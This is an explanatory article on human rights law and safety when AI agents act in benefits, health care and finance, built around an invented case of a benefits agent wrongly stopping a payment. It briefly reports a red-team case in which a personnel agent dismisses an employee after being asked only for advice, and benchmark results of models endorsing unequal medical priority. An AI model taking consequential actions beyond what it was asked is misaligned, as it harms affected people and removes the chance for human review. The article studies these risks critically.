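# Human rights and safety when AI agents act in health, finance and social services

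## What is an AI agent, and what changes when it acts instead of advising?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it take actions, usually over several steps, towards a goal that someone has set. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database the agent can search and edit, an email account, a payment system or a web form. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Hospitals, banks and government offices can use agents to book appointments, move money or process applications, where a wrong action can leave someone without treatment, savings or the means to buy food. This danger concerns both human rights law, which covers what institutions owe the people they deal with, and AI safety, which covers how to keep a system's behaviour within its proper limits.

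In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described agents as systems that act on their own, communicate, respond to changes around them and pursue goals. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert of a 2025 symposium at Oxford, treats this definition as the root of current thinking. Companies began to market agents built on language models in late 2024, and the label spread. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found it applied to everything from systems that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. They proposed defining agents as software that can make plans to fit its situation in environments where the results of an action are uncertain. For the people affected by these systems, Simon and colleagues' simpler distinction, that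 generative AI creates content while agents act, is more useful.

### The working cycle

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent puts the model inside a loop. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the many existing designs to one general procedure, which starts from a request and a goal. The software places the request in the agent's context, the running body of information that the model works from. The model then selects an action, which may be reasoning (such as drawing up a plan), calling an outside tool, or checking earlier steps. The software adds the result to the context, and the next action starts from there. The loop repeats until a stopping condition is met, such as finishing the task or reaching a limit on the number of steps.

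A tool call is one action through outside software, such as reading a file, sending a message or making a payment. The model writes a short piece of text that names a tool and fills in the details, and the surrounding program carries out the call. The people who build an agent can therefore add a check that can block a call before it runs. Zhao and colleagues treat mandatory approval and interruption as constraints on execution that the agent cannot bypass. An instruction telling the agent to ask first is much weaker protection, since it works only when the model follows it.

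### An invented case: renewing food benefits

In this invented example, a benefits office uses an agent to check once a year whether each household still qualifies for help buying food. Dana works in a warehouse, earns 950 dollars every two weeks, and has told the office that she makes 1,900 dollars a month. The monthly income limit for her household is 2,200 dollars. The agent's goal is to complete her renewal, which it does in six steps.

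| Step | What the agent does | What changes outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the file | Opens Dana's renewal form and last year's record | Nothing |
| 2. Request payroll data | Sends her identity details to a payroll data service | An outside company learns that the office is checking her |
| 3. Match the data | Compares her wages with what she reported | Nothing |
| 4. Draft a notice | Writes a letter telling her that she earns too much | Nothing, while the letter stays a draft |
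| 5. Change the eligibility record | Sets her status to "not eligible" | Her next payment stops |
| 6. Close the case | Marks the renewal as complete | The file leaves the caseworkers' queue, and Dana has to appeal or apply again |

The letter is wrong. The payroll data covered a month with three paydays, which anyone paid fortnightly has about twice a year, and the agent treated that month's total of 2,850 dollars as her normal monthly income.

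Up to the fourth step, this mistake is only bad advice, because a caseworker who reads the draft can count the paydays and throw the letter away. Advice becomes action at the fifth step, when the agent changes the record and the payment system stops the money Dana needs for groceries without anyone having read anything. Closing the case then removes the most likely occasion for staff to notice the mistake. The division between advice and action is not exact, because the payroll request was already an action, and it took away a little of Dana's privacy that no correction can restore.

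The loop also lets a small error affect later steps. Once the figure of 2,850 is in the context, the draft, the record and the closure all depend on it. Mitchell and colleagues single out such cascading errors as the accuracy problem of multi-step agents. If an agent gets each of six steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right in about 89% of renewals (0.98 to the sixth power is 0.886). An office with 10,000 renewals a year would then have more than 1,100 with a mistake. Real errors are not independent, and a later step sometimes catches an earlier one, so these figures are only illustrative. At that rate, an agent could leave the office with many faulty records, whereas a system that only advises would leave it with faulty drafts.

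### Chatbots, fixed rules and scores

A chatbot in the same office would tell Dana which papers to send. Its answer could be wrong and lead her to lose her benefit, but she would have to act on it first. Simon and colleagues recall that the first version of ChatGPT had to respond at once and could not operate beyond its own boundaries. Products with the same chat window now search the web, run code and use other services, so assessing any of them requires knowing which tools it can reach.

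Fixed-rule automation also acts. A program that stops payments whenever recorded income passes 2,200 dollars would cut Dana off just as the agent did. But a programmer wrote every branch of that program in advance, the same input always gives the same result, and an auditor can read the rule that did the damage. An agent chooses its steps case by case. It might ask Dana for another pay slip and close her neighbour's file without asking. This flexibility lets it handle an employer's handwritten letter that no programmer foresaw, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that outcomes can also vary across similar situations. Such variation is an annoyance in a shop, but in a benefits office it means that two households with the same income may get different answers.

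A scoring system only ranks people. It might put Dana in the top tenth of claimants for risk of misreported income, but a person or another program decides what happens next. An agent can call a scoring system as one of its tools and then change a record based on the score, without anyone checking the score first.

Buyers cannot rely on a product's name to tell these apart. According to an account on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the panel on agents at a law-firm conference in London in September 2026 agreed that the market is full of misused terms and that a product sold as "agentic AI" may not be agentic.

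### Who acts for whom

Delegation means giving an agent authority to act within stated limits on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. In the invented case, the benefits office is both the principal and the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. There may well be more than one developer, as when one firm trains the language model and another builds a benefits product on top of it. Sarah Murphy, a company lawyer who spoke at the London conference, warned that a single product can rely on models from several providers, each with its own terms of service. According to Mondaq, these can add up to hundreds of legal terms that change at short notice. An affected person is someone whose interests the agent's actions affect, whether or not that person uses it. Here that includes Dana and her children,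 who may appear in the file only as a household size.

Dana might also have an agent of her own, on her phone, that fills in the renewal form, uploads her pay slips and answers the office's questions. She would then be the principal, and the company that offers the agent would probably be both its developer and its deployer. If this agent enters the wrong income, the office may hold a false statement against her that she never typed. The office must also find out whether Dana has authorised the agent to act for her, and for what. Rob Price, co-founder of the agent platform Futuria, told the same conference that organisations think a good deal about the agents they send out but little about those they receive.

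Dana chose her own agent and can delete it. But she never agreed to the benefits office's agent, may not know that it exists, and cannot switch to another office.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without a human decision, and it comes in degrees. Mitchell and colleagues arrange systems on a scale of five levels according to how much the model controls:

- At the lowest level the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. It summarises Dana's file and the program prints the summary.
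- A router chooses between paths that programmers wrote, such as "simple renewal" and "needs review".
- A tool-calling system selects a function and the details to enter in it.
- A multi-step agent works with tools that people have provided, but the model determines which to use, when, how, and whether to carry on.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

The benefits agent belongs on the fourth level. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build agents at the fifth level. Their position paper relies on a review of products and earlier research, and does not count actual harms. They also focus mostly on the control that a user gives up. In a benefits office, that user is the institution, while much of the risk falls on other people.

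Autonomy alone is also a poor guide to danger. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in a 2025 paper that Simon and colleagues discuss, separate it from three other dimensions, which are efficacy (how many effects a system has in the world and how significant they are), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). A thermostat is low on all of them, and a self-driving car is far higher. An agent doesn't have to be very clever to do serious harm if it is connected to an important database. The benefits agent does one narrow clerical job, so its generality is low and its goal fairly simple, yet it can stop a family's food money by changing one field.

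An institution can limit an agent's autonomy by deciding where a person fits in the cycle. Sagar Shah, of the consultancy McKinsey, described three arrangements at the London conference, according to Mondaq. With a *human in command*, the agent may prepare the work but takes no binding action without sign-off, so Dana's renewal would remain a draft until a caseworker approved it. With a *human in the loop*, the person takes part in the decision and can redirect the agent while it works, for example by telling it to count only two paydays. With a *human on the loop*, the agent keeps renewing cases and a supervisor steps in when something looks wrong. "Human in the loop" can reasonably cover the first two arrangements, because in both a person can stop or redirect the change to Dana's record before it takes effect. A supervisor on the loop may find her case only afterwards, which helps her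 if the office can undo the closure before she misses a payment.

There is steady pressure towards the looser arrangement. Participants in the symposium that Simon and colleagues summarise observed that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that rigidly requiring a human in the loop often defeats the point of using an agent. Shah expected most live uses to keep a person involved in consequential decisions for another six to twelve months, and more of the repeatable work to move to supervision alone over two to three years. This is a consultant's forecast and should be treated with some caution, but yearly renewals are highly repeatable and would be an obvious candidate. Whether a person with the power to approve decisions actually catches the errors is a separate, empirical question.

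### How long a task can an agent complete?

How much work an institution is tempted to hand to an agent depends partly on how long a task the agent can complete. Using data from real work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The hours measure a task's difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent runs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, corrects the same misreading of its own similar measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

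The main caveat is that these are a company's own estimates about its own research, and even there the results varied widely. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. None of the tasks involved renewing food benefits, and a benefits office could hardly accept a success rate of 46%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam estimates that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long, after an adjustment in the agents' favour.

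Agents also do worse where software cannot check the answer. In November 2026, METR added tasks that require judgement to its tests, including designing new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In Dana's renewal, software can check the total of her pay slips but not whether she had a good reason for sending them late.

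## What makes a domain sensitive for an agent?

A domain is sensitive when a wrong action in it can seriously harm a person's health, livelihood, liberty or rights. Health care, finance and social services all qualify, but a hospital still has to work out which tasks it can safely hand to an agent. The same hospital agent may order printer paper and cancel operations. Even in shopping, which seems harmless, an agent may infer something that its user has told only her doctor. It therefore helps to consider what makes an individual action dangerous before classifying a whole domain.

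### Six criteria

The most obvious criterion is how severely an error can harm someone. If an agent in an emergency department puts a stroke patient behind one with a sprained ankle, the delay can leave the stroke patient disabled for life. The same error can also hurt some people much more than others. Losing 50 dollars would only irritate some households, but others need that money for several days' food.

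Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action before it causes lasting harm. An opinion piece on Mondaq puts agents that work in mailboxes and file servers at the safe end of its scale, because people can usually recover from a deleted item. It puts payments and actions in the physical world at the other end. But restoring a record doesn't always undo the harm. In the invented food-benefits case, a caseworker can set Dana's status back to "eligible" in a minute. That protects her fully if it happens the day before her payment is due, but a week later her family has already gone without.

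A domain is also more sensitive when the people affected depend on the service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, note that people who apply for essential public benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority. A traveller whose agent books a bad hotel can switch to another agent, but an elderly man cannot go to another authority if an agent cuts his home care from eight hours a week to five. He may also hesitate to complain, because the same office will set his hours again next year.

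An agent that handles confidential data can do harm even when it completes its task perfectly. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that an agent with access to several parts of someone's life can infer illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. For instance, an agent that helps someone cancel old subscriptions may see monthly payments to an addiction clinic. The paper is a policy brief and does not measure how often agents make such inferences.

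Some errors are also harder to notice than others. Dana will see within days that her payment is missing. But if an agent wrongly leaves a woman off a list for breast cancer screening, she gets no letter to question or appeal, and may learn of the error only when she has symptoms. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem among consumers, who may never see the options their agent rejected.

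The last criterion is the number of people an action reaches at once. An agent that misreads a rule can repeat the mistake across a whole office, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects only her own cases. One error can also affect a single person in several ways. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that a faulty eligibility decision could propagate across public programmes that depend on each other. If Dana's children get free school meals because the household receives food benefits, one wrong field can end both the benefits and the school meals.

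### Lists of uses and kinds of data

The AI Act draws its line mainly with a list. Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk. This label does not ban a use but attaches duties to it, which for Annex III start in December 2027. In the area of essential services, the high-risk uses are:

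- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them, when a public authority does this or someone else does it on the authority's behalf
- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and prioritising emergency patients.

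The benefits office's agent would clearly be high-risk. Requiring a caseworker's signature would not change that, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems on the list, including those that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work. Separate programs that read Dana's form or sorted her documents might qualify. But the European Commission treats linked components, including those of agentic systems, as a single system when together they materially influence a decision about a person. This makes sense for agents, since the harm to Dana came from the whole sequence of steps.

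With a list, developers and buyers can find out whether a system is high-risk before anyone gets hurt, although providers themselves judge whether an exemption applies. However, the categories don't always match the potential for harm. An AI system that sets the price of health insurance is high-risk, but the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, excludes from the insurance category systems that check whether a claim is valid or how much to pay. A patient with a hospital bill of 40,000 euros would probably care more about the claim than the premium.

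The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lists sensitive kinds of information rather than sensitive uses. Its "special categories" are data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Financial data are not on the list, so a bank balance gets only the law's ordinary protection, even though an agent with access to the account may be able to withdraw all the money in it.

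### Grading actions by their consequences

The alternative is to judge an action by what it could do, whatever its sector. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose classifying uses of AI by their potential impact on well-being, safety and legal obligations, then assessing the risk and matching human oversight to it. In their scheme, a person only needs to monitor a low-risk system but takes part in the decisions of a medium- or high-risk one. The scheme grades whole uses, but for an agent it makes sense to grade each tool call, because a single renewal includes both reading a file and stopping a payment.

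The weakness of grading is that someone has to predict the consequences. Kandikatla and Radeljić give financial fraud detection as an example of a system that a person can supervise "on the loop", without slowing it down. But a false alarm that freezes an account can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The European Commission is stricter about public benefits. It considers a system that flags possible fraud high-risk even if a human investigates every flag, because a flag can lead to benefits being delayed, suspended or refused. The organisation that does the grading may also have an incentive to choose a low grade, because that saves staff time.

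### A hospital booking and a pregnancy

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book rooms. According to the European Commission's draft, systems that schedule medical appointments or estimate healing times for room and bed management fall outside the emergency category. This seems right on an ordinary day, when the worst outcome is that someone waits in a corridor. But when the hospital is full, choosing who gets a room can mean choosing who gets treatment. The draft classes a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. A booking agent could begin to do this without any change to its software, yet its classification depends on a purpose that the provider wrote down beforehand. Under the GDPR, a booking on the cancer ward is special-category data however busy the hospital is, because it reveals something about the patient's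 health.

Grading works better for the booking agent. The hospital could let it book a free consulting room on its own, but require a nurse's decision before it moves a patient out of isolation or gives away the last intensive-care bed. This only works if the agent can tell these cases apart. If the booking system doesn't record that a patient has a weakened immune system, moving her looks to the agent like any other room change.

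In the second case, which is invented, a shopping agent infers that its user is pregnant because she buys folic acid and unscented lotion and cancels her wine subscription. Ordinary shopping is not in Annex III. The Act's stricter treatment of profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, does not change that, because it only removes exemptions from systems already on the list. The GDPR reaches further because it protects health data, and pregnancy is a matter of health. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the details customers enter to order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even when the medicines need no prescription. The ruling does not settle whether a pregnancy inferred from ordinary shopping is health data, but it makes it hard for a company to argue that a shopping basket contains none.

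Grading by consequence separates the actions an agent might take after guessing that a woman is pregnant. Reordering her folic acid is harmless, but putting a cot at the top of a screen she shares with a violent partner could be dangerous, and the disclosure can't be undone. However, a company that grades only tool calls, such as purchases and messages, would miss the inference itself, which the model can make before it calls any tool. The GDPR's list of sensitive data helps at this earlier stage because it covers the inference.

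Neither listing uses nor grading actions is enough alone. A list can set a minimum that no deployer can argue its way out of. Grading can then identify the dangerous actions within a listed use, and those that nobody thought to list.

### When a user turns a general-purpose agent to a sensitive task

A user can ask a general-purpose agent to book a holiday and, ten minutes later, to handle a benefits claim. Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, which fits such agents badly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that it has been unclear whether a provider can avoid the high-risk label just by describing its agent's purpose differently, or whether authorities may look at how people use the agent.

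If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as much-needed clarity. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that it may set a high bar, since many providers explicitly mention recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

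A caseworker might let a general-purpose office agent decide benefits claims. The danger to claimants is the same however the provider described the agent, but the agent's legal classification depends on that description. If the provider advertised it for any office task, it is high-risk even if no benefits office ever uses it, and the provider takes on the full set of duties even if the agent mostly books meetings. If the provider clearly ruled out benefits decisions in all its materials, the agent is not high-risk, and the caseworker is using it outside its purpose. The benefits office may then become the provider in law, because it has changed what the agent is for.

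The agent on Dana's phone falls into a different gap, because the benefits category covers only systems for public authorities or those acting on their behalf, and this agent acts for her. A wrong income figure from it can cost her the same payment as a mistake by the office. Yet a specialised assistant for claimants would fall outside the category, and a broadly marketed agent would be high-risk only because a benefits office might use it too. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue more generally that risk categories fixed in advance do not adequately cover agents that have continuing access to sensitive data and make decisions users cannot see, trace or reverse. Dana's case supports this argument, but extending the category to every personal assistant would also burden tools that could help people complete difficult forms.

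### Fewer errors, but all in one group

Assessing a system or an action does not show how errors fall across a population. In a hypothetical benefits office, an agent handles 100,000 renewals a year and wrongly closes 1% of them, or 1,000 cases. If the office corrects 40% of these in time, 600 households lose a payment. Staff with a 4% error rate would make 4,000 errors, and at the same correction rate 2,400 households would lose a payment. On these totals, the agent causes a quarter as many lost payments, and an office that kept human processing out of caution would leave 1,800 more households without a payment.

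The totals don't show which households these are. Caseworkers make mistakes for many reasons, such as tiredness, a lost page or a misread date, so suppose that their errors fall evenly across all claimants. The agent's errors may all share one cause. Suppose that they all come from the mistake in Dana's case, treating a month with three paydays as typical, and that 10,000 of the 100,000 households are paid fortnightly.

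| | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures among 10,000 households on fortnightly wages | 1,000 (10%) | 400 (4%) |
| Wrong closures among the other 90,000 | 0 | 3,600 (4%) |
| All wrong closures | 1,000 (1%) | 4,000 (4%) |
| Households on fortnightly wages that lose a payment after repairs | 600 | 240 |

Households on fortnightly wages are two and a half times as likely to face a wrong closure with the agent as with staff, while everyone else is better off. More generally, if all the agent's errors fall on one group, that group is worse off than with staff when its share of the caseload is smaller than the agent's error rate divided by the staff's. Here the threshold is 1% divided by 4%, or a quarter of the caseload, so any group of fewer than 25,000 households would be worse off. For households paid fortnightly, the difference between the agent and staff is smaller if caseworkers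 also tend to miscount paydays.

A shared cause can also make repair harder. If the person who reviews a closure relies on the same monthly payroll total as the agent, she will probably confirm the mistake, and the group's repair rate will be well below 40%. The same households may also suffer repeatedly. If errors were independent and occurred at a 4% rate, only about 16 households in 10,000 would have a wrong closure two years in a row, but a flaw in how the agent counts income can cause wrong closures for the same family at one renewal after another.

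On the other hand, errors with a single cause are easier to fix once someone finds it. The office can search for every household with three paydays in the month, reopen those cases and correct the agent before the next round, but no single search would find 4,000 unrelated slips. However, an office that monitors only its overall error rate would see it fall from 4% to 1% and have little reason to look further. To find the problem, it would have to compare error rates between groups, including some that few people would think to check, such as workers paid every two weeks.

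## Which human rights are at stake, and who has to protect them?

In the hypothetical benefits office, the agent made a quarter as many errors as the staff, but each household that wrongly lost a payment would still have a claim against the office. Human rights belong to individuals, so an institution cannot answer one family's claim by pointing to the families it treated correctly. The best-known list of these rights is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration isn't a treaty, but two covenants of 1966 made most of its contents binding on the states that ratify them. The first covers civil and political rights, including privacy and fair procedure, and the second covers economic, social and cultural rights, including health and social security. The United States has never ratified the second covenant, so a claimant there depends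 mainly on domestic law.

### The duties of states and companies

States have a duty to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. Respecting a right means not infringing it. If a benefits office stops Dana's food money without good grounds, the state itself has infringed her right, even if it bought the agent from a company. Protecting a right means stopping others from infringing it, for example by regulating the payroll data service that holds Dana's wages. Fulfilling a right means taking positive steps, such as funding the benefit and employing enough people to correct mistakes. An office that dismissed those people after adopting an agent could breach this duty even if the agent worked quite well.

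Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights, whether or not the state does its part. This calls for human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and answering for the harm that a company's activities may cause. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), explains that the responsibility extends to AI systems that a company buys from others. A bank whose agent wrongly freezes an account therefore cannot just blame the developer. The developer has its own responsibility, which begins when it decides what the agent can do without asking for approval.

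### Privacy

The agent had to send its payroll request outside the benefits office, whereas a prediction of Dana's income can stay within it. An agent also chooses where to look, so it may collect information that nobody meant it to see.

In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, published its early thinking on AI agents. Although this is not formal guidance, it shows how two principles of data protection apply to agents. The first is purpose limitation, which requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. The ICO warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. For example, the UK government wants to experiment with agents that handle the paperwork when someone moves house, such as updating their electoral registration and signing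 them up with a new doctor. A purpose as broad as "helping with a move" gives a single agent reasons to open both electoral and health records.

The second principle, data minimisation, limits an organisation to the data it needs for its purpose. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law-firm commentary on the ICO's work, notes that organisations may be tempted to give agents unrestricted access to data and systems. If the payroll connection also returns Dana's sick leave and union dues, the office has acquired sensitive data it didn't need. A developer can prevent this by making the tool return only certain fields. Too little data can also cause harm. A tool that returned only a monthly total, without the dates of Dana's paydays, could lead to the same mistake that made her lose the benefit. The GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited, so the agent should have the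 payday dates but not the sick leave or union dues.

Someone must also be responsible for the personal data an agent uses. In law, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and one that handles it on the controller's behalf is a processor. In Dana's case the benefits office would normally be the controller, and the company that hosts the agent a processor. If the host kept her pay records to improve its own product, it would become a controller for that use. The ICO expects these roles to be harder to determine when several suppliers contribute to one agent. But according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the ICO is clear that an organisation remains responsible even when its AI system has agency, so the benefits office cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the agent made the decision.

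The ICO points out that agents could also help people use their privacy rights. The agent on Dana's phone could request a copy of her file and find the three paydays before the office does.

### Equality, health and social security

In other areas, too, the harm often begins when a system acts on its output. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a failure catalogued in 2025 by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. A manager asks a personnel agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. If the agent had only given bad advice, the manager would have had time to reconsider. The paper treats this failure as one result of agents' general tendency to proceed when they are uncertain.

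An agent can turn a bias into unequal treatment in the same way. For example, a clinic's agent might phone patients in English and cancel the referrals of those who do not confirm. It applies the same rule to everyone, but patients who speak little English lose their places far more often. This may be indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The households on fortnightly wages would have a harder case, since equality laws rarely protect people on the basis of how often they are paid. They would probably have to show that the agent's errors fall mainly on a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority.

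Models can also openly favour unequal treatment. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models' answers against the Universal Declaration, found that some models used differences between human groups to justify unequal medical priority. Such an answer is objectionable even from a chatbot, and an agent that controls a waiting list could put it into practice.

The right to health includes access to care, though it does not guarantee good health. Suppose a hospital's model estimates an 80% chance that a patient will miss her appointment. A clerk could use the estimate to send her a reminder, but an agent might give her slot to someone else. She could then travel two hours by bus and find that she no longer has an appointment.

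Social security includes help for people who cannot otherwise afford necessities. Dana lost this help when the agent changed her record. The UN committee that monitors the covenant on economic and social rights has held since 2008 that authorities must give reasonable notice and offer legal recourse before they interfere with someone's social security. An agent can also infringe the right to social security by doing nothing, for example by leaving an application in a queue because it cannot read a scanned page.

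### Fair procedure and effective remedy

Fair procedure lets people learn the case against them and answer it before an impartial decision is made. The benefits agent wrote Dana's letter, stopped her payment and closed her file in one run, so she never had a chance to mention the third payday. A risk score would at least have left time for a caseworker to phone her.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* explains that, under UK law, people can contest automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and ask for a human to intervene. In 2025, however, Parliament relaxed some of the restrictions on making such decisions, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*. It also matters how the model treats fair procedure. In tests for *UDHRBench*, ChatGPT-5 said yes when asked whether someone should use illegally obtained evidence if it conclusively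 proves guilt. An agent that applied the same reasoning might end a benefit because of a bank statement that the office had no right to see.

An effective remedy means that a wronged person can actually have a decision reviewed and corrected, and receive compensation. A Council of Europe meeting report explains that people struggle to obtain justice when systems are opaque, because they cannot contest a decision that nobody can explain. The ICO notes that understanding why an agent acted may take an intensive investigation of its logs. An agent may also close the case, as it did with Dana's, so that no employee is still working on it when she calls.

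Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that responsibility can "disappear into the system" as agents enter health care and finance (United Nations, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, automatic transcript). He wanted an identified person to have the time, competence and independence to alter or stop a system.

### When should a state hold back?

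Türk's office, the OHCHR, published a report on AI and the duties of states on 18 June 2026. The OHCHR applies due diligence, usually associated with companies, to states as well. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, traces the report's reasoning to much older disputes. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that a smelter's fumes caused to land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters, because it must have known of them and failed to warn British ships.

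The same principle applies to AI when a state knows, or ought to know, that a system may cause harm. The OHCHR argues that researchers have already documented biased outcomes and errors caused by automation, so states cannot claim to be surprised by them. A benefits office therefore has a duty to look for such problems before its own agent has harmed anyone. It is less clear how specific the warning must be. Perhaps nobody has written about benefits agents mishandling months with three paydays, but an office that tested the agent on last year's files would have had a good chance of finding the mistake.

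According to García Salamanca, the OHCHR considers that interactions between agents make AI systems even more opaque, and that states must do more as a result. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* reports a call for due diligence that covers the cumulative effects of multiple agents. For example, a hospital's agent might record that a patient missed an appointment, a benefits agent might treat this as a failure to cooperate and cut the patient's payments, and a housing agent might react to the loss of income. Testing each agent separately could miss the combined effect.

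The OHCHR says that a state should refrain from deploying AI in a sensitive area, or prohibit its use there, if it cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists these areas as law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications. They would clearly include Dana's renewal but not a private bank's lending agent, although the state would still have to regulate the bank.

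This recommendation relies on the precautionary principle, which allows a state to act against a serious risk before harm is fully proven. García Salamanca concludes that the state would, in effect, have to show that a system was safe, instead of claimants having to prove that it had hurt them. But refusing to use an agent can also harm people. In the hypothetical office, 1,800 more households lost a payment when staff did the work than when the agent did. Precaution is more convincing when an office does not know how often its agent is wrong, or cannot restore a payment before a family runs out of food.

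García Salamanca also criticises the report for containing little about enforcement. The report ends by recommending that states use the OHCHR's advisory services and proposes no binding way to make an unwilling government comply.

### Buying an agent

Public authorities often buy AI from private companies, so the contract is an early opportunity to protect people. CADE reports the OHCHR's concern that procurement rules may lack binding human rights standards. The Working Group had examined the same problem in 2025, drawing on written submissions from more than 75 states, businesses, civil society groups and academics. It found that a few large companies dominate AI design, which limits buyers' choices and often ties them to one vendor. Public buyers also have little time to question vendors' claims, and often know much less about the technology than the vendors do.

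Some governments have begun to standardise what they ask of suppliers. Chile's model tender language, for example, includes requests for statistical measures of fairness, analyses of bias and additional data protection. These would be useful for a system that scores benefit claims. The Working Group concentrated on such "narrow" systems, but anyone buying an agent also has to ask what it will have the power to do. A model that passed every fairness test could still have permission to close Dana's case without notice. The contract should therefore state which records the agent may change and what information the supplier must hand over when a claimant appeals.

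### Do human rights bind companies?

Companies are not parties to human rights treaties. In a resolution on digital technologies, the UN Human Rights Council (2021) called states the "primary duty-bearers" and encouraged both states and technology companies to follow the Guiding Principles. A sceptic might conclude that the benefits office has human rights obligations while its supplier has only advice to follow.

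This is largely true of the treaties themselves, but the state's duty to protect requires it to control what companies do, normally through legislation. Under the GDPR, for example, a regulator can fine the supplier of Dana's agent without mentioning a human rights treaty. Protection is weaker where a state has not passed such laws. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty in this field, covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. But the Working Group notes that each signatory can decide how far, if at all, the convention's measures apply to other companies. The measures would apply to the supplier of the benefits office's agent, but perhaps not to the supplier of Dana's.

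The Working Group wants to narrow this gap. When it presented its report, it called on businesses to disclose their use of AI and set up ways for people to complain, according to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). It also favoured shifting the burden of proof to AI providers. That shift would help someone like Dana, who could hardly show from outside how the agent had calculated her income. In July 2026 the OHCHR and the organisation BSR launched a programme to build due diligence into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

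In a speech on 7 September 2026, Türk called for agreed red lines and independent verification, and said he would write to AI companies, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). His open letter, a week later, addressed both AI companies and states. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news report, relays his warning that agent failures could leave whole populations without drinking water, heating or financial services. He called self-regulation an urgent but insufficient first step, and argued that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept.

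The letter creates no legal duty, and most of its examples are catastrophes. But according to the Turkish report *BM Komiseri Türk'ten yapay zeka riskleriyle mücadele için acil ve anlamlı eylem*, Türk also wrote that the automation of essential services is leaving marginalised people further behind. This is much closer to Dana's situation than a failure of the water supply is.

### Are rights too vague for engineers?

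An engineer needs the benefit's own rules to work out how the agent should average Dana's wages, because her right to social security doesn't settle that. Human rights law is more helpful about the order of the agent's steps. It requires notice, so the letter must reach Dana before the payment stops. A developer can build this order into the payment tool and test it.

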